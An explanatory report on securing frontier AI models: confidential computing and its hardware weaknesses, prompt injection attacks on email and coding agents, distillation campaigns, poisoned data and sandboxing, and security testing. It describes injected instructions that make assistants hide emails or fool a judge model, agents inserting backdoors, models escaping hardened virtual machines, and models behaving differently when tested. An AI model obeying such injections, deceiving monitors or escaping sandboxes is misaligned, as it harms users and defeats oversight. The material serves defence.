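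In the same update, Anthropic reported on its prototype of a research environment under extreme security. The original plan included physical controls to match the isolated networks. Anthropic focused mainly on measuring how much isolation slows people's work, and set the physical controls aside in favour of other tasks. It has therefore learned less about how much escorts, searches and double doors would add to the delay.

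## Can hardware protect a model while it is running?

Encryption protects stored weights, but they normally have to be decrypted for the model to run. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a joint paper by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs (now Irregular), explains that running a model requires full access to its weights, the user's input and the answer. Homomorphic encryption, a way to compute on data without decrypting it, is not yet fast enough for large models. The machine therefore holds a readable copy of the weights while the model runs, and on an ordinary server anyone who controls the operating system can access it.

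Confidential computing confines that copy to a hardware-protected area, called a trusted execution environment (TEE), that even the server's operating system can't read. When Gekker and colleagues asked leaders in industry, government and civil society to rank priorities for AI security, confidential computing came fourth in importance.

### From a cold start to a readable model

Suppose a developer rents a server and wants to load a model onto its AI chips. Products differ in the details, but the process is broadly this:

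1. The root of trust is the identity key that the chip received at the factory. The key is meant never to leave the hardware, and the manufacturer's certificates let other people recognise its signatures.
2. When the server starts, the hardware computes a digital fingerprint of each piece of software before running it. This is a measured start-up.
3. The developer's key service sends the server a random number that it will use only once. The hardware signs that number together with the fingerprints, which produces the attestation. The random number stops an attacker from reusing an old attestation.
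4. The key service checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with those the developer has approved. If everything matches, it sends the key to the weights in a form that only this protected area can open.
5. The protected area decrypts the weights and runs the model, with debugging tools switched off because they could read its memory.
6. If the model is spread over several chips, they encrypt the data they exchange.

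An administrator who alters the software so that it copies the weights also alters its fingerprint, and the key service then withholds the key.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two ways to load a model's weights onto an AI chip. The simpler design sends the decryption key straight to the AI chip, so the server's ordinary processor (the host) only passes along encrypted data. The other design also needs a protected area on the host. The host decrypts the weights there and encrypts them again for the AI chip, so a weakness in either chip can expose the model.

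### What the operator can still see and do

Confidential computing does little to keep a model available, because a cloud company's administrators can usually still shut down a protected machine, which takes the model offline. They can usually also reconfigure or duplicate the machine, but a duplicate is no use to them unless it passes attestation too.

The operator can also watch activity around the protected area. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a study of NVIDIA's system, found that the host encrypts the content of certain commands to the AI chip but not the data that organises their queue. The researchers found the system hard to analyse because parts of it are proprietary.

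Traces like these can reveal customers' prompts. In *TDXRay*, Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) reconstructed prompts from protected machines with Intel processors, using only software that a cloud operator could run. Before a model processes a prompt, a program called a tokeniser looks up each fragment of text in a table. The operator can infer the fragments from which parts of memory the tokeniser uses. The tokeniser runs on the host, so protection on the AI chip doesn't prevent this.

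The researchers warned Apple, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI in November 2025. They also built a tokeniser whose memory use looks the same for any text, and found the loss of speed acceptable. The attack is probably a much smaller threat to the weights, because a chip multiplies them in much the same order whatever their values.

### Where current chips fall short of SL5

NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell chips support confidential computing. The table compares current commercial chips with the main requirements that Thiergart and colleagues set in the SL5 draft.

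| SL5 requirement for an AI chip | Current commercial chips |
|---|---|
| Attestation based on a key in the hardware | Available, but NVIDIA's system also relies on the host's attestation |
| Encrypted links between chips | Available on NVIDIA's own links |
| Memory that stays closed to the host even if an attacker controls it | On Blackwell, depends on the host's protected area |
| A signature check on all code | On Blackwell, also depends on the host's protected area |
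| Protection against physical tampering | Outside the makers' threat models |
| A defence against harmful sequences of approved operations | None |

Pattern Labs and Anthropic summarise three conditions that RAND set for confidential computing at SL4 and SL5. The hardware must include protection against physical attack, it must generate and keep the key to the weights itself, and the code must be audited and signed. A developer can audit its own code, but it can't meet the first condition with chips whose makers exclude physical attack from their threat model, the set of attacks they undertake to resist.

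Published accounts conflict on whether a model's weights are encrypted in the AI chip's memory. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes them as encrypted. According to *CloakLM* (2026), Hopper and Blackwell chips hold them unencrypted and rely on access rules to keep unauthorised code out, because decrypting them at every use would be too slow. *CloakLM*'s account is more specific and fits the SL5 draft, which calls for tamper protection around AI chips' memory because data there is unencrypted during computation.

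Because an NVIDIA chip depends on its host, a flaw in the host's Intel or AMD processor can undermine the chip's security. Thiergart and colleagues point to Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design in which the AI chip controls its own memory and the developer doesn't have to trust the host.

### The price in speed

Asad and Grunseid ran the same models on one server with eight NVIDIA B200 chips, with protection on and then off. With protection on, well-configured systems answered requests about 1–3% slower. Standard software was 30–40% slower in some set-ups, and training was 10–13% slower.

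Most of the avoidable loss comes from how the host sends commands. Each command takes about 12 microseconds longer under protection because it travels through an encrypted channel. In a test that imitated one step of a language model's work, the host sent about 181 commands and protection made the step take 2.41 times as long. When the software bundled the commands into one, the step took 1.04 times as long.

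Better software helps less in training, where the loss comes from encrypting the traffic between chips. A 10–13% loss would add roughly $100 million to $150 million to the cost of a training run that would otherwise use $1 billion of computing.

These results may not hold for the largest models. Eight B200 chips have about 1.46 terabytes of usable memory in total, so an uncompressed 2-terabyte model would need more than one server. Asad and Grunseid didn't measure traffic between servers, which they expect to be harder to protect efficiently. They work for Confidential.ai, and their study assumed the system was secure. They note that NVIDIA, which sells the chips, has also reported a low single-digit percentage loss for answering requests.

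Engineers lose some of their usual tools as well. NVIDIA restricts detailed timing and performance tracing in protected mode because both could leak information.

Gekker and colleagues reported in July 2026 that Microsoft and OpenAI were working to bring confidential computing to the systems that serve customers, as were Amazon and Anthropic. Most current efforts protect a model while it runs but not while it is trained, so checkpoints can still be exposed during training.

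### Cheap attacks on protected memory

In autumn 2025, researchers disclosed three physical attacks on the protected areas of server processors. Each uses an interposer, a small circuit board that the attacker fits between a processor and its memory.

Researchers at KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and the University of Birmingham developed Battering RAM, as KU Leuven announced. A team from Georgia Tech and Purdue University built WireTap, as SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reported. Many of the same people then extended the method to newer memory, as *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes.

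| Attack | Equipment | Access | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Under €50 | Brief access to the server's motherboard | Reads and writes protected memory on Intel servers; can plant hidden code in protected machines on AMD servers |
| WireTap | Under $1,000 | Physical access to the server | Extracts an Intel attestation key within 45 minutes |
| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | Physical access and control of the operating system | Extracts attestation keys from fully updated Intel servers and other secret keys from AMD ones |

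The interposer works because of a weakness in how server processors encrypt memory. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted text, which both Battering RAM and TEE.fail exploit. Intel's earlier technology for personal computers varied the encryption each time but could protect only 512 megabytes of memory. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel dropped that variation in the server version so that it could protect up to a terabyte.

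Intel told the researchers that no software update can remove the shortcut from existing processors. *TEE Anchor* describes waiting for new hardware without the shortcut as unrealistic in 2026.

Intel, AMD and Arm told the Battering RAM team that physical attacks were outside their products' threat models, according to The Hacker News (2025). AMD repeated this for TEE.fail in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and said it planned no fix. Intel also kept its position in *TEE.fail* (2025). Responding to the two earlier attacks, Intel (2025) recommended an optional setting on newer processors that gives more protection against methods like Battering RAM, and advised customers to check how well the machines they rely on are physically protected.

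That advice is reasonable for a server in a guarded building, but it narrows what confidential computing can protect against. The technology still protects against an intruder who has taken over the operating system remotely, and against a cloud administrator who never enters the server hall. It does much less against a technician with tools and physical access to the server. KU Leuven names maintenance staff as possible attackers and warns that the attack leaves no trace.

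Chuang and colleagues cite an earlier estimate of about $170,000 for this kind of equipment. It now costs under $1,000, which is within the budget RAND assigns to its weakest class of attacker, so the main obstacle is getting to the machine. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes TEE.fail as a three-minute attack. Even the stricter alarm rule for a Red Zone allows guards five minutes to arrive, so escorts and searches at the door would matter more than alarms.

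A model is harder to protect when it runs on a customer's own premises. The customer controls both the building and the operating system, so the developer has to rely on the hardware under conditions that its makers exclude from their security claims.

Some attacks don't need physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracted the secret behind the attestation keys of AMD's Milan server processors. Milan dates from 2021, so a developer could avoid this flaw by refusing to release keys to those processors.

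### What a valid attestation proves

A valid attestation proves that someone with a genuine chip's key signed a statement about which software the machine had loaded. To conclude from this that the weights are safe, the developer also has to trust that:

- nobody has extracted the chip's key
- the manufacturer designed the chip properly and guards its own signing keys
- the approved software has no flaw that an attacker could use after start-up
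- the machine is in the building where it is supposed to be
- the people who approve software are honest and careful

Extracting the attestation key from one chip can endanger models on other machines. Suppose a developer's key service accepts any genuine, up-to-date Intel processor. An attacker could buy a server with one, extract its attestation key at home and use it to sign a false attestation for an unprotected machine. If the false attestation lists the approved software, the service would send that machine the key that decrypts the weights. The attacker would still need the encrypted weights but would never have to enter the developer's data centre.

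Chuang and colleagues demonstrated much of this. They ran AI workloads without protection while passing NVIDIA's attestation, and presented an attestation from another computer's NVIDIA chip as their own. Their targets included a front end for a language model but no frontier developer's servers.

The most practical defence is a list of approved machines, which lets the key service reject a processor the attacker has bought even if its signature is valid. *TEE Anchor* proposes a version in which an organisation vouches for the machines it controls. With such a list, only the approved machines need guarding, but the developer must again trust whoever runs the building.

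*A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the Weight Custody Manifest, a specification for developers who send models to customers. The confidential computing company OPAQUE released it in September, and OPAQUE's Imran Siddique says it "protects the model from the customer". The developer signs a list of conditions that a machine must meet, and the weights stay encrypted until the machine proves that it meets them. The developer can withdraw access later if the conditions change, but this can't recall a copy that someone has already extracted.

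OPAQUE says it tested the exchange on an NVIDIA H100, a Hopper chip, and on AMD and Intel servers in the cloud. The public demonstration proves much less because it runs both sides of the exchange in one ordinary program, with synthetic evidence and a placeholder key. The accompanying suite of 91 checks skips the cryptographic verification of AI chips. Passing all 91 shows that the code follows its own rules, but a developer still has to test the real hardware separately. The system also cannot distinguish a genuine signature from one made with a stolen key. OPAQUE acknowledges this and refers users to the research on physical attacks.

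### A sealed module for the weights

Gekker and colleagues propose replacing the protected area with a secure weight module, a tamper-resistant device that would store the weights and do all the computing. Participants in their study ranked it eighth in importance. Companies already keep encryption keys in small devices of this kind, but the module would have to enclose something close to a full AI chip.

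Even the best hardware-protected areas depend on dozens of components, and a flaw in any of them can expose the model's weights. An alternative would be a hardware module with no operating system and no general-purpose instructions. It would accept a prompt and return an answer through fixed circuits, with no command to read out the weights. Engineers might also be able to prove mathematically that such a simple device has certain security properties, which is impractical for today's processors.

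Among other designs, Gekker and colleagues suggest writing the weights into memory that nobody can change afterwards. This suits a finished model but not training, which changes the weights constantly, so the training cluster would need other protection.

The module is probably several years away from production. Leading firms estimate that tamper resistance against the most capable states, which is only one part of the work, will take 18 months to four years to develop. Gekker and colleagues suggest aiming for a performance loss below 10%. Engineers also need a safe way to update the module's built-in software, since each update changes the fingerprint that attestation relies on.

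Even a perfect module would return answers that a competitor could use to train another model, a practice called distillation. To counter this, the module could show less of its working or add small random changes to its output. Gekker and colleagues consider the problem unsolved for many uses.

### Checking where an answer came from

Attestation provides evidence about the machine, but a developer can also check the model's output for signs of an attack. An intruder might swap the approved model for an altered one, change its answers on their way to the user, or hide pieces of the stolen weights in ordinary-looking answers to get them past the limits on outgoing data.

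A company can use a zero-knowledge proof to show that an output came from a particular model without revealing the model's weights. But according to MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, such proofs slow a model down by several orders of magnitude. If the model ran a thousand times slower, an answer that normally takes two seconds would take more than half an hour.

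Anthropic has built a faster check that aims for high assurance instead of mathematical proof. The prototype, announced in October 2026, runs on the systems that serve Anthropic's customers and checks that outputs come from a specific set of weights. Anthropic renamed the project from "provable inference" to "inference verification" because the old name suggested too narrow a method. It also began signing all the tokens that pass between its internal systems, so that a later system can detect any change. The signing has already caught one extremely rare glitch, which was harmless.

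An accidental fault is easier to detect than an attack because nobody is trying to hide it. Anthropic's update does not report how often the prototype would detect a deliberate substitution. Even a perfect check would miss someone who copied the weights another way without changing the model's outputs.

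## What do application controls catch that the perimeter misses?

A device that limits outgoing data counts bytes, and attestation identifies hardware and software. Neither examines what a customer asks for or what a document contains, so a request can come from a valid account, over an approved connection, to a genuine chip running approved software, and still do harm. An outsider may hide instructions in material that the model reads for an honest user. The attacker may also be a customer who collects the model's answers to train a competing model. Developers can bring in contaminated data or software, and a model can write harmful code inside a system it is authorized to use.

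### One hostile email

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on an email assistant. A user asks the assistant to check for urgent messages. One message looks like marketing but contains an instruction to mark another email, about a contract deadline, as read and leave it out of the summary. The assistant obeys, and the user gets a summary with no sign that anything is missing. The attack works because the model receives both the user's request and the email as text and has no fully reliable way to tell which instructions to follow.

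Grzelak and colleagues recommend several controls that would apply if the attacker also wanted the assistant to forward the contract to an outside address.

A tool allowlist names the actions the assistant may take, and software outside the model blocks all others, even if the email persuades the model to try them. If the product only summarises mail, the list can leave out sending, so the assistant can't send the contract to anyone. But many people also want the assistant to reply to mail, so the list will often include sending.

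Narrow permissions limit what each permitted tool can do. With read-only access to the mailbox, the assistant can't mark the deadline email as read. A developer might also restrict who the assistant can send mail to. Allowing only saved contacts would be better than allowing anyone who has written to the user before, because the attacker has just written to the user.

User approval requires a person to confirm risky or irreversible actions, such as sending email, before the model can take them. The user would see an unfamiliar address beside the contract and probably refuse. The approval notice has to be generated from the actual request, not the model's description of it, because a compromised model may misdescribe a harmful request as harmless. The user also has to read the notice, which is unlikely if there are a hundred a day. Few products would ask before marking a message as read, so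 that part of the attack would probably succeed.

If the user and the agent have separate identities, the mail service can allow the user to forward contracts but refuse the same request from the assistant. Grzelak and colleagues recommend composite identities, which link each action by the agent to the person it is acting for. The log would then also show that the assistant, not the user, marked the deadline email as read.

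A deterministic filter applies fixed rules to everything entering or leaving the model, such as allowing only a safe subset of web formatting. It could remove white text on a white background, or a link that would send data to an attacker's website. It won't detect a hostile instruction written in ordinary, visible words.

Even with all these controls, the assistant could leave the deadline out of its summary, since that requires no tool. The product could reduce this risk by using ordinary software to list every unread message below the summary.

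### How often do models obey?

Developers also train models to ignore instructions in the material they read, and models have become much better at this. In a public competition run by Dziemian and colleagues, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, most of them from 2025. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Contestants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, advantages that real attackers often lack.

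The Decoder reported that a newer model, Claude Opus 5, resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios. In a broader test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers succeeded against it 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts. Weaker models remain much easier to trick. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark that includes older and cheaper models, found that 19.6% of attacks succeeded on average.

An agent's vulnerability to attack also depends on its working environment. According to VentureBeat, 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment all failed. When the same model operated a graphical interface, attackers had a 57.1% success rate by the 200th attempt, even with safeguards on.

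Averages like these can understate the danger because an attacker can fail 199 times in private, find a message that works, and send it to everyone who uses the same assistant. When Dziemian and colleagues repeated successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. One group of nearly identical messages, which presented the conversation as a simulation, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

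AI agents can also search for hostile wording. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) had 16 agents look for wording to use in each of 100 scenarios. The agents worked in teams, shared notes and had up to 320 attempts per scenario. In one scenario, a model books a tutoring session, and the booking tool's reply contains an instruction to record the user's vital signs in a health app.

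Gemini 4 Argon, the most resistant model tested, withstood the attack in 66 of the 100 scenarios. Three open-weight models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, each withstood it in only one. The attacker's strength made a large difference. Over the first 150 attempts, Argon withstood the attack in all 100 scenarios when weaker Gemini models ran the attacking agents, but in 87 when Argon itself ran them. A model that resists current attackers may therefore fail as attacking models improve.

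These results don't show how often an attack on a Google product would succeed. Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind switched off the defences that normally surround the Gemini models. They also chose mostly harmless target actions, which a model has less reason to refuse, and after every attempt they gave the attacking agents a score showing how close they had come. A real attacker seldom gets such detailed feedback, but can often open an account and practise on the same product.

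### Defences outside the model

According to The Decoder, OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. If so, some controls must work even after the model has followed a hostile instruction.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tested Progent, a system that checks an agent's tool calls against a permission policy outside the model. Without a defence, attacks succeeded 58% of the time in a workplace chat application and 19% of the time in a banking one. With Progent, the average success rate across applications was 4.2% for standard attacks and 2.6% for attacks designed to get around it. By contrast, adaptive attacks on defences that work through the model's own text have raised success rates from nearly zero to more than 90%. The study calls this contrast suggestive because it tested Progent against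 only one kind of hand-written adaptive attack.

A tool filter, which selects the tools a task needs before the model reads any outside text, did even better in *IterInject* (2026), cutting the attack success rate against a DeepSeek model from 47.8% to 0.4%. Such a filter works best when the user's request makes clear which tools it needs. A request like "deal with my email" might need almost any mail tool.

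Many products also use a second model to judge whether the first model's answer is safe. This judge can recognise a threat or a suspicious request that no fixed rule describes, but it reads text that an attacker may have influenced. In the email example, a hidden instruction could make the assistant include a sentence in its answer telling the judge that the security team has already approved it. The judge then has the same difficulty as the assistant in distinguishing evidence from instructions.

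The two models can therefore fail together. Suppose, for illustration, that an attack gets past the assistant 2% of the time and the judge misses 10% of bad answers. If those failures were independent, 0.2% of attacks would get past both. If the wording that got an attack past the assistant also got it past the judge half the time, the figure would be 1%. Models do share weaknesses. In tests by Dziemian and colleagues, attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on other models 44% to 81% of the time.

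A deterministic filter doesn't interpret text, so an attacker can't persuade it, and engineers can test it with ordinary software tests. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) examined attacks in which the user tries to make a model disclose protected information. Every defence that relied on the model eventually failed, the strongest after 247 to 277 rounds. With output filtering, nothing leaked in 15,000 attacks. Filtering is easier when the developer knows in advance what must not leak, such as a password. A confidential contract is harder to protect because a model can paraphrase it in many ways.

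### When the customer is the attacker

A customer can copy a model through its interface without tricking it. Distillation, which trains a "student" model on a stronger "teacher" model's answers, is often legitimate. Toner (2026) told a US Senate committee that Google distils its own larger Gemini models into the cheaper Flash models, and that academics commonly distil other companies' models for research. Model extraction, which tries to reconstruct a model's weights from its answers, takes many queries, as distillation does, so some of the same defences apply.

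In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI jointly warned about unauthorised distillation. They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies consider distillation the core of these companies' development strategy, and they call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it omits the cost of data obtained this way. China's embassy in Washington had denied similar accusations earlier that year, according to TechRadar.

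Anthropic published its own figures the same month. The table shows the traffic it attributed to five Chinese companies.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | About 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million | About 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | About 860,000 |
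| Zhipu (Z.AI) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | About 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | About 20,000 |

The figures count exchanges, so they don't measure how much any student model improved. Anthropic competes with these companies. It also shares intelligence with the authorities, so the agencies' warning may rest partly on the same evidence.

Distilling a model raises some of the same concerns as stealing its weights, because the new model doesn't inherit the original's safeguards. In Anthropic's research, distilling a frontier model could help another model gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the collected answers contained little about those subjects.

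Rate limits are the simplest defence, but they work poorly against a customer with thousands of accounts. Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. That is about 850 per account, or one every 100 seconds, which a programmer running several coding agents might also reach. A limit of 100 a day would frustrate that programmer, while the attacker could keep up the same volume with 30,000 accounts.

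Account checks make extra accounts harder to obtain. Anthropic can require identity verification when it sees signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail. But the companies often buy access through proxy services, known as transfer stations, that use false identities, stolen payment cards and keys stolen from legitimate customers. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another. Anthropic therefore tries to trace suspicious accounts to the organisation behind them and act against the whole network.

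Pattern detection looks for behaviour that would be unusual for a real customer. The NSA, CISA and FBI suggest watching for new accounts that immediately use their maximum allowance and for subscriptions with far more traffic than one person would generate. They also want model developers, cloud companies and resellers to compare records, since each may see only part of a campaign. Anthropic has built classifiers that recognise attempts to extract its models' reasoning. In response, one company sent more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique, to find out which techniques still worked. Most failed, but the company used the successful ones in a larger campaign.

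Developers can also make the answers less useful for training. Claude now summarises its reasoning, which gives a student model less to imitate but also leaves honest customers less to check. The agencies recommend subtly altering responses to suspected distillers. If the suspicion is wrong, a paying customer gets worse answers without knowing why. The agencies also report that distillers already have quality checks to detect such countermeasures.

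Stronger safeguards can also push attackers towards other models. According to Anthropic, Zhipu tried to distil the cyber abilities of Claude Fable, gave up when the model's safeguards degraded its results, and switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model because it considered their safeguards weaker.

The hardest traffic to detect comes from real users. Anthropic found that Moonshot had forwarded almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude over ten days and had saved at least some of the exchanges. The requests looked natural because they came from real customers, who thought they were using Moonshot's Kimi model. SenseTime, another Chinese company, bought records of conversations with Claude from data vendors. Anthropic can try to shut down the resellers that record such conversations, but it can't recall records they have already sold.

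### Poisoned data and components

Developers can also let an attack in when they download a dataset, a model or a software library. The network lets the file through because an employee with permission requested it.

Grzelak and colleagues want developers to record the provenance of each training dataset (where it came from and what it contains) and how far they trust it. Suppose a developer learns in June that someone has been altering pages on a popular website since March. Good records would show which datasets contain pages copied from the site since then, and which models were trained on them. Without those records, the developer might have to treat every recent model as suspect.

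Provenance helps after someone discovers a problem, but it doesn't show whether the data is harmless. If an attacker alters a web page before the developer copies it, the provenance record will be accurate even though the page is poisoned. Someone can also tamper with the data later, while staff are filtering or labelling it. Grzelak and colleagues warn that the tools for this work are often built in-house with weak security, and they want security teams to scan them and test them with attacks, as they would any other important system.

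Downloaded models carry a more immediate risk because some file formats can run an attacker's code when the file is loaded. The Safetensors format is designed to prevent this by storing only the weights and descriptive information. The weights may still contain a backdoor, a harmful behaviour that someone trained into the model to appear only after a particular signal.

Digital signatures can protect downloaded models from tampering, as well as a developer's own weights. Grzelak and colleagues recommend Sigstore, a signing tool that Google helped develop and that has a library for AI models. Signing stops an attacker from passing off an altered copy as the original, provided the downloader checks the signature and knows whose signature to expect.

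Developers need an inventory of the software libraries they use and where they use them. If researchers disclose a flaw in PyTorch, for example, the security team can use the inventory to find which machines to repair. The inventory is much less useful for flaws that nobody has reported, which is one reason Grzelak and colleagues also call for mock attacks on the infrastructure.

### Code that a model writes

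An agent may write a program and run it before anyone has read the code. Grzelak and colleagues want both the agent and the code it writes to run in a sandbox that gives them only the access they need. The sandbox can be a virtual machine, a hardened container (a lighter way to separate programs on the same computer) or a separate physical machine.

Suppose a user asks an agent to tidy a spreadsheet, and a hidden instruction in one cell makes the agent write a program that searches for passwords and sends them to an attacker. If the program runs in a sandbox that contains only the spreadsheet and has no network connection, it finds no passwords and can't send anything out. It might still damage the spreadsheet, so it is safer to keep the original outside the sandbox.

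Unlike a filter, the sandbox does not need to recognise the program as hostile to stop the theft. It applies the same limits whether the model is following an honest request, obeying a hostile one or making an error. Engineers can also test whether it blocks a network connection without predicting what the model will write. That is why Grzelak and colleagues consider its limits a stronger assurance than output filters.

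Those limits hold only if the sandbox has no flaw that the code can exploit, and OpenAI's strongest models have found ways out of hardened virtual machines. Users also tend to want agents to do more than an isolated sandbox allows. Each connection to a mailbox, a database or the internet makes the agent more useful, but also increases what a hostile instruction can make it do. Grzelak and colleagues recommend giving those connections their own narrowly limited credentials.

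A sandbox also can't protect against code that does its damage later. In an example from Dziemian and colleagues, a hidden instruction directs a coding agent to insert a backdoor while it fixes a bug. The code may run harmlessly in the sandbox and become dangerous only when a company adds it to a product. The code therefore needs review before it leaves the sandbox, and if the reviewer is another model, a comment in the code may fool it too.

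## How can anyone tell whether the controls work?

A company can have every control described so far and still lose a model because someone set one of them up wrongly. Security teams therefore go looking for mistakes before an attacker finds them. Grzelak and colleagues describe four functions that share this work at Google:

- Vulnerability management continuously scans the company's systems for known flaws, including the systems that hold code, training data and models.
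- Detection and response looks for attackers who have got past the controls, then contains and removes them.
- Threat intelligence studies who is attacking, what they want and which techniques they use.
- Red teaming attacks the company's own systems to find weak defences and to see whether the detection team notices.

All four pass what they find to each other and to remediation, the work of fixing it. If threat intelligence learns of a new technique, the red team tries it. If the technique works, vulnerability management writes an automatic scan for the flaw it exploits, which leaves the red team free to look for something new.

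### One unlisted copy

Suppose a developer's inventory lists three copies of a model's weights. The developer's threat intelligence team learns that criminals have started searching companies' temporary storage for very large files. The red team runs the same search from an ordinary engineer's account and finds a fourth copy, which 400 employees can read.

The response team cuts off access to the file but keeps it as evidence. An engineer made the copy 77 days ago to test a faster way of loading the model, then forgot about it. The team finds no suspicious access in the logs, but they go back only 60 days. For the first 17 days, the team has to look for indirect signs of theft, such as large outgoing transfers in the network records.

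Deleting the file would not stop someone from making another copy. The company therefore changes the permissions so that engineers can't write weights to temporary storage, keeps its logs for longer, and scans all its storage for files that look like weights. The scan finds two more partial copies.

The red team then tries again, this time renaming the file and splitting it into pieces. Once those attempts fail too, the company can close the finding. It also plants a harmless dummy file every month to check that the scan still works.

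The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, tells auditors in its *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) to check that a company has tied each fix to a finding, had a responsible manager approve it, and tested the model again afterwards. It also tells them to compare the company's list of models with its training logs and deployment systems. That comparison could reveal a model that someone trained and never listed. It would probably miss the forgotten copy, because copying a file doesn't involve a training run.

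### Why thousands of passes prove so little

A permission is fairly easy to test. If an account can't read a file today, it won't be able to tomorrow unless someone changes something. A model is harder to test because its answers vary. If a prompt makes it reveal a password 2% of the time, there is about a 90% chance that five test runs will all pass.

More trials help, but less than one might expect. Suppose testers run 10,000 independent trials and see no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

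(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10,000) ≈ 0.0003

The testers can therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, a failure rate above about 3 in 10,000. But at that rate, a product would fail 300,000 times in a billion uses. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about 3 million trials without a failure.

Even this bound assumes that the trials resemble real use. If testers run 100 prompts 100 times each, they learn a lot about those 100 prompts and little about any others. A model may also behave better when it recognises a test. OpenAI wants its teams to track whether models do this during training, according to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜.

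The bound doesn't hold against an attacker who chooses the input. Suppose one prompt in a trillion defeats a filter. Ten thousand random trials have about a one in 100 million chance of including such a prompt, but an attacker who finds one by searching can use it every time. Grzelak and colleagues conclude that automated tests on sample inputs are less useful for AI than for ordinary software, and that red teams matter more.

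Engineers can read the code of a simple access check and work out what it will do with any input an attacker chooses, but nobody can do this with a large model's weights. Evidence about the controls that guard the weights can therefore be stronger than evidence about what the model will refuse to do, as long as those controls don't rely on a model's judgement.

### What each kind of evidence can show

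| Evidence | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Documents and certificates | The company has a policy, and the required processes exist in the areas examined | Whether staff follow the policy elsewhere |
| Configuration checks | The current setting on every machine scanned | Machines missing from the inventory; settings that are correct but too weak |
| Penetration tests | Flaws that skilled testers can exploit in the systems the company selects | Systems the company leaves out |
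| Attempted weight theft by a hired team | Whether a team with a given budget and starting point can get the weights out unnoticed | Stronger or more patient attackers |
| Bug bounties, which pay outsiders for flaws | Flaws that outsiders can find and choose to report | Internal systems; flaws that finders keep or sell |
| Outside audit with internal access | Whether practice matches policy in the areas sampled | Other areas; skilled concealment |
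| Written safety or security case | Whether the evidence supports the overall claim, and which assumptions it needs | False assumptions that nobody questions |

Documents take little effort to check but are often too vague to test. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the safety policies that AI companies publish. One developer, which had promised controls that would make stealing its weights "extremely difficult for non-state actors", scored 0% for quantitative containment thresholds. A tester would at least know what to try if the developer had promised to withstand ten professionals with $1 million for six months.

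A certificate applies only to what is in its scope, so a company might hold an ISO 27001 certificate that covers its offices and customer accounts but not its training cluster. The Cloud Security Alliance tells auditors to confirm that training environments, data pipelines and deployment systems are all in scope.

A staged theft tests many controls at once. A developer could hire a team, give it an ordinary employee's account, and ask it to steal a dummy file with the same size and protection as the real weights. Only a few managers would know about the exercise, so it would also test whether the security staff notice.

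If the red team succeeds, the developer has found a route that a thief could use. If it fails, the result applies only to attackers of similar strength. Ten professionals working for several months would roughly match RAND's OC3 class, but no developer is likely to hire 1,000 specialists for years to imitate an OC5 operation. The team also can't bribe or threaten staff. The developer can partly make up for this by giving the team a more privileged account, as if a spy had already recruited its owner.

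The lack of known thefts is much weaker evidence. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. But if a state had secretly copied a model, there would be no public record of it. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) count at least two frontier companies that have had AI research secrets stolen, and they think many other cases have probably stayed secret.

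### Automated attackers

Anthropic ran bug bounties between April 20 and September 11, 2026 on the classifiers meant to stop people from using its models to make biological weapons. It then built an automated red-teaming system and tested it on the same eight questions against the same three generations of classifier. The system beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 pairings of question and classifier, and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, compared with weeks to months for the bounties.

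This test covered misuse filters, so it provides no evidence about whether someone could steal Claude's weights. An attack on a filter needs only prompts, and software can try many of them quickly. Stealing weights may also involve networks, buildings and people, and one clumsy attempt can alert the defenders. Anthropic designed the comparison and judged the results itself. It plans to publish a fuller account.

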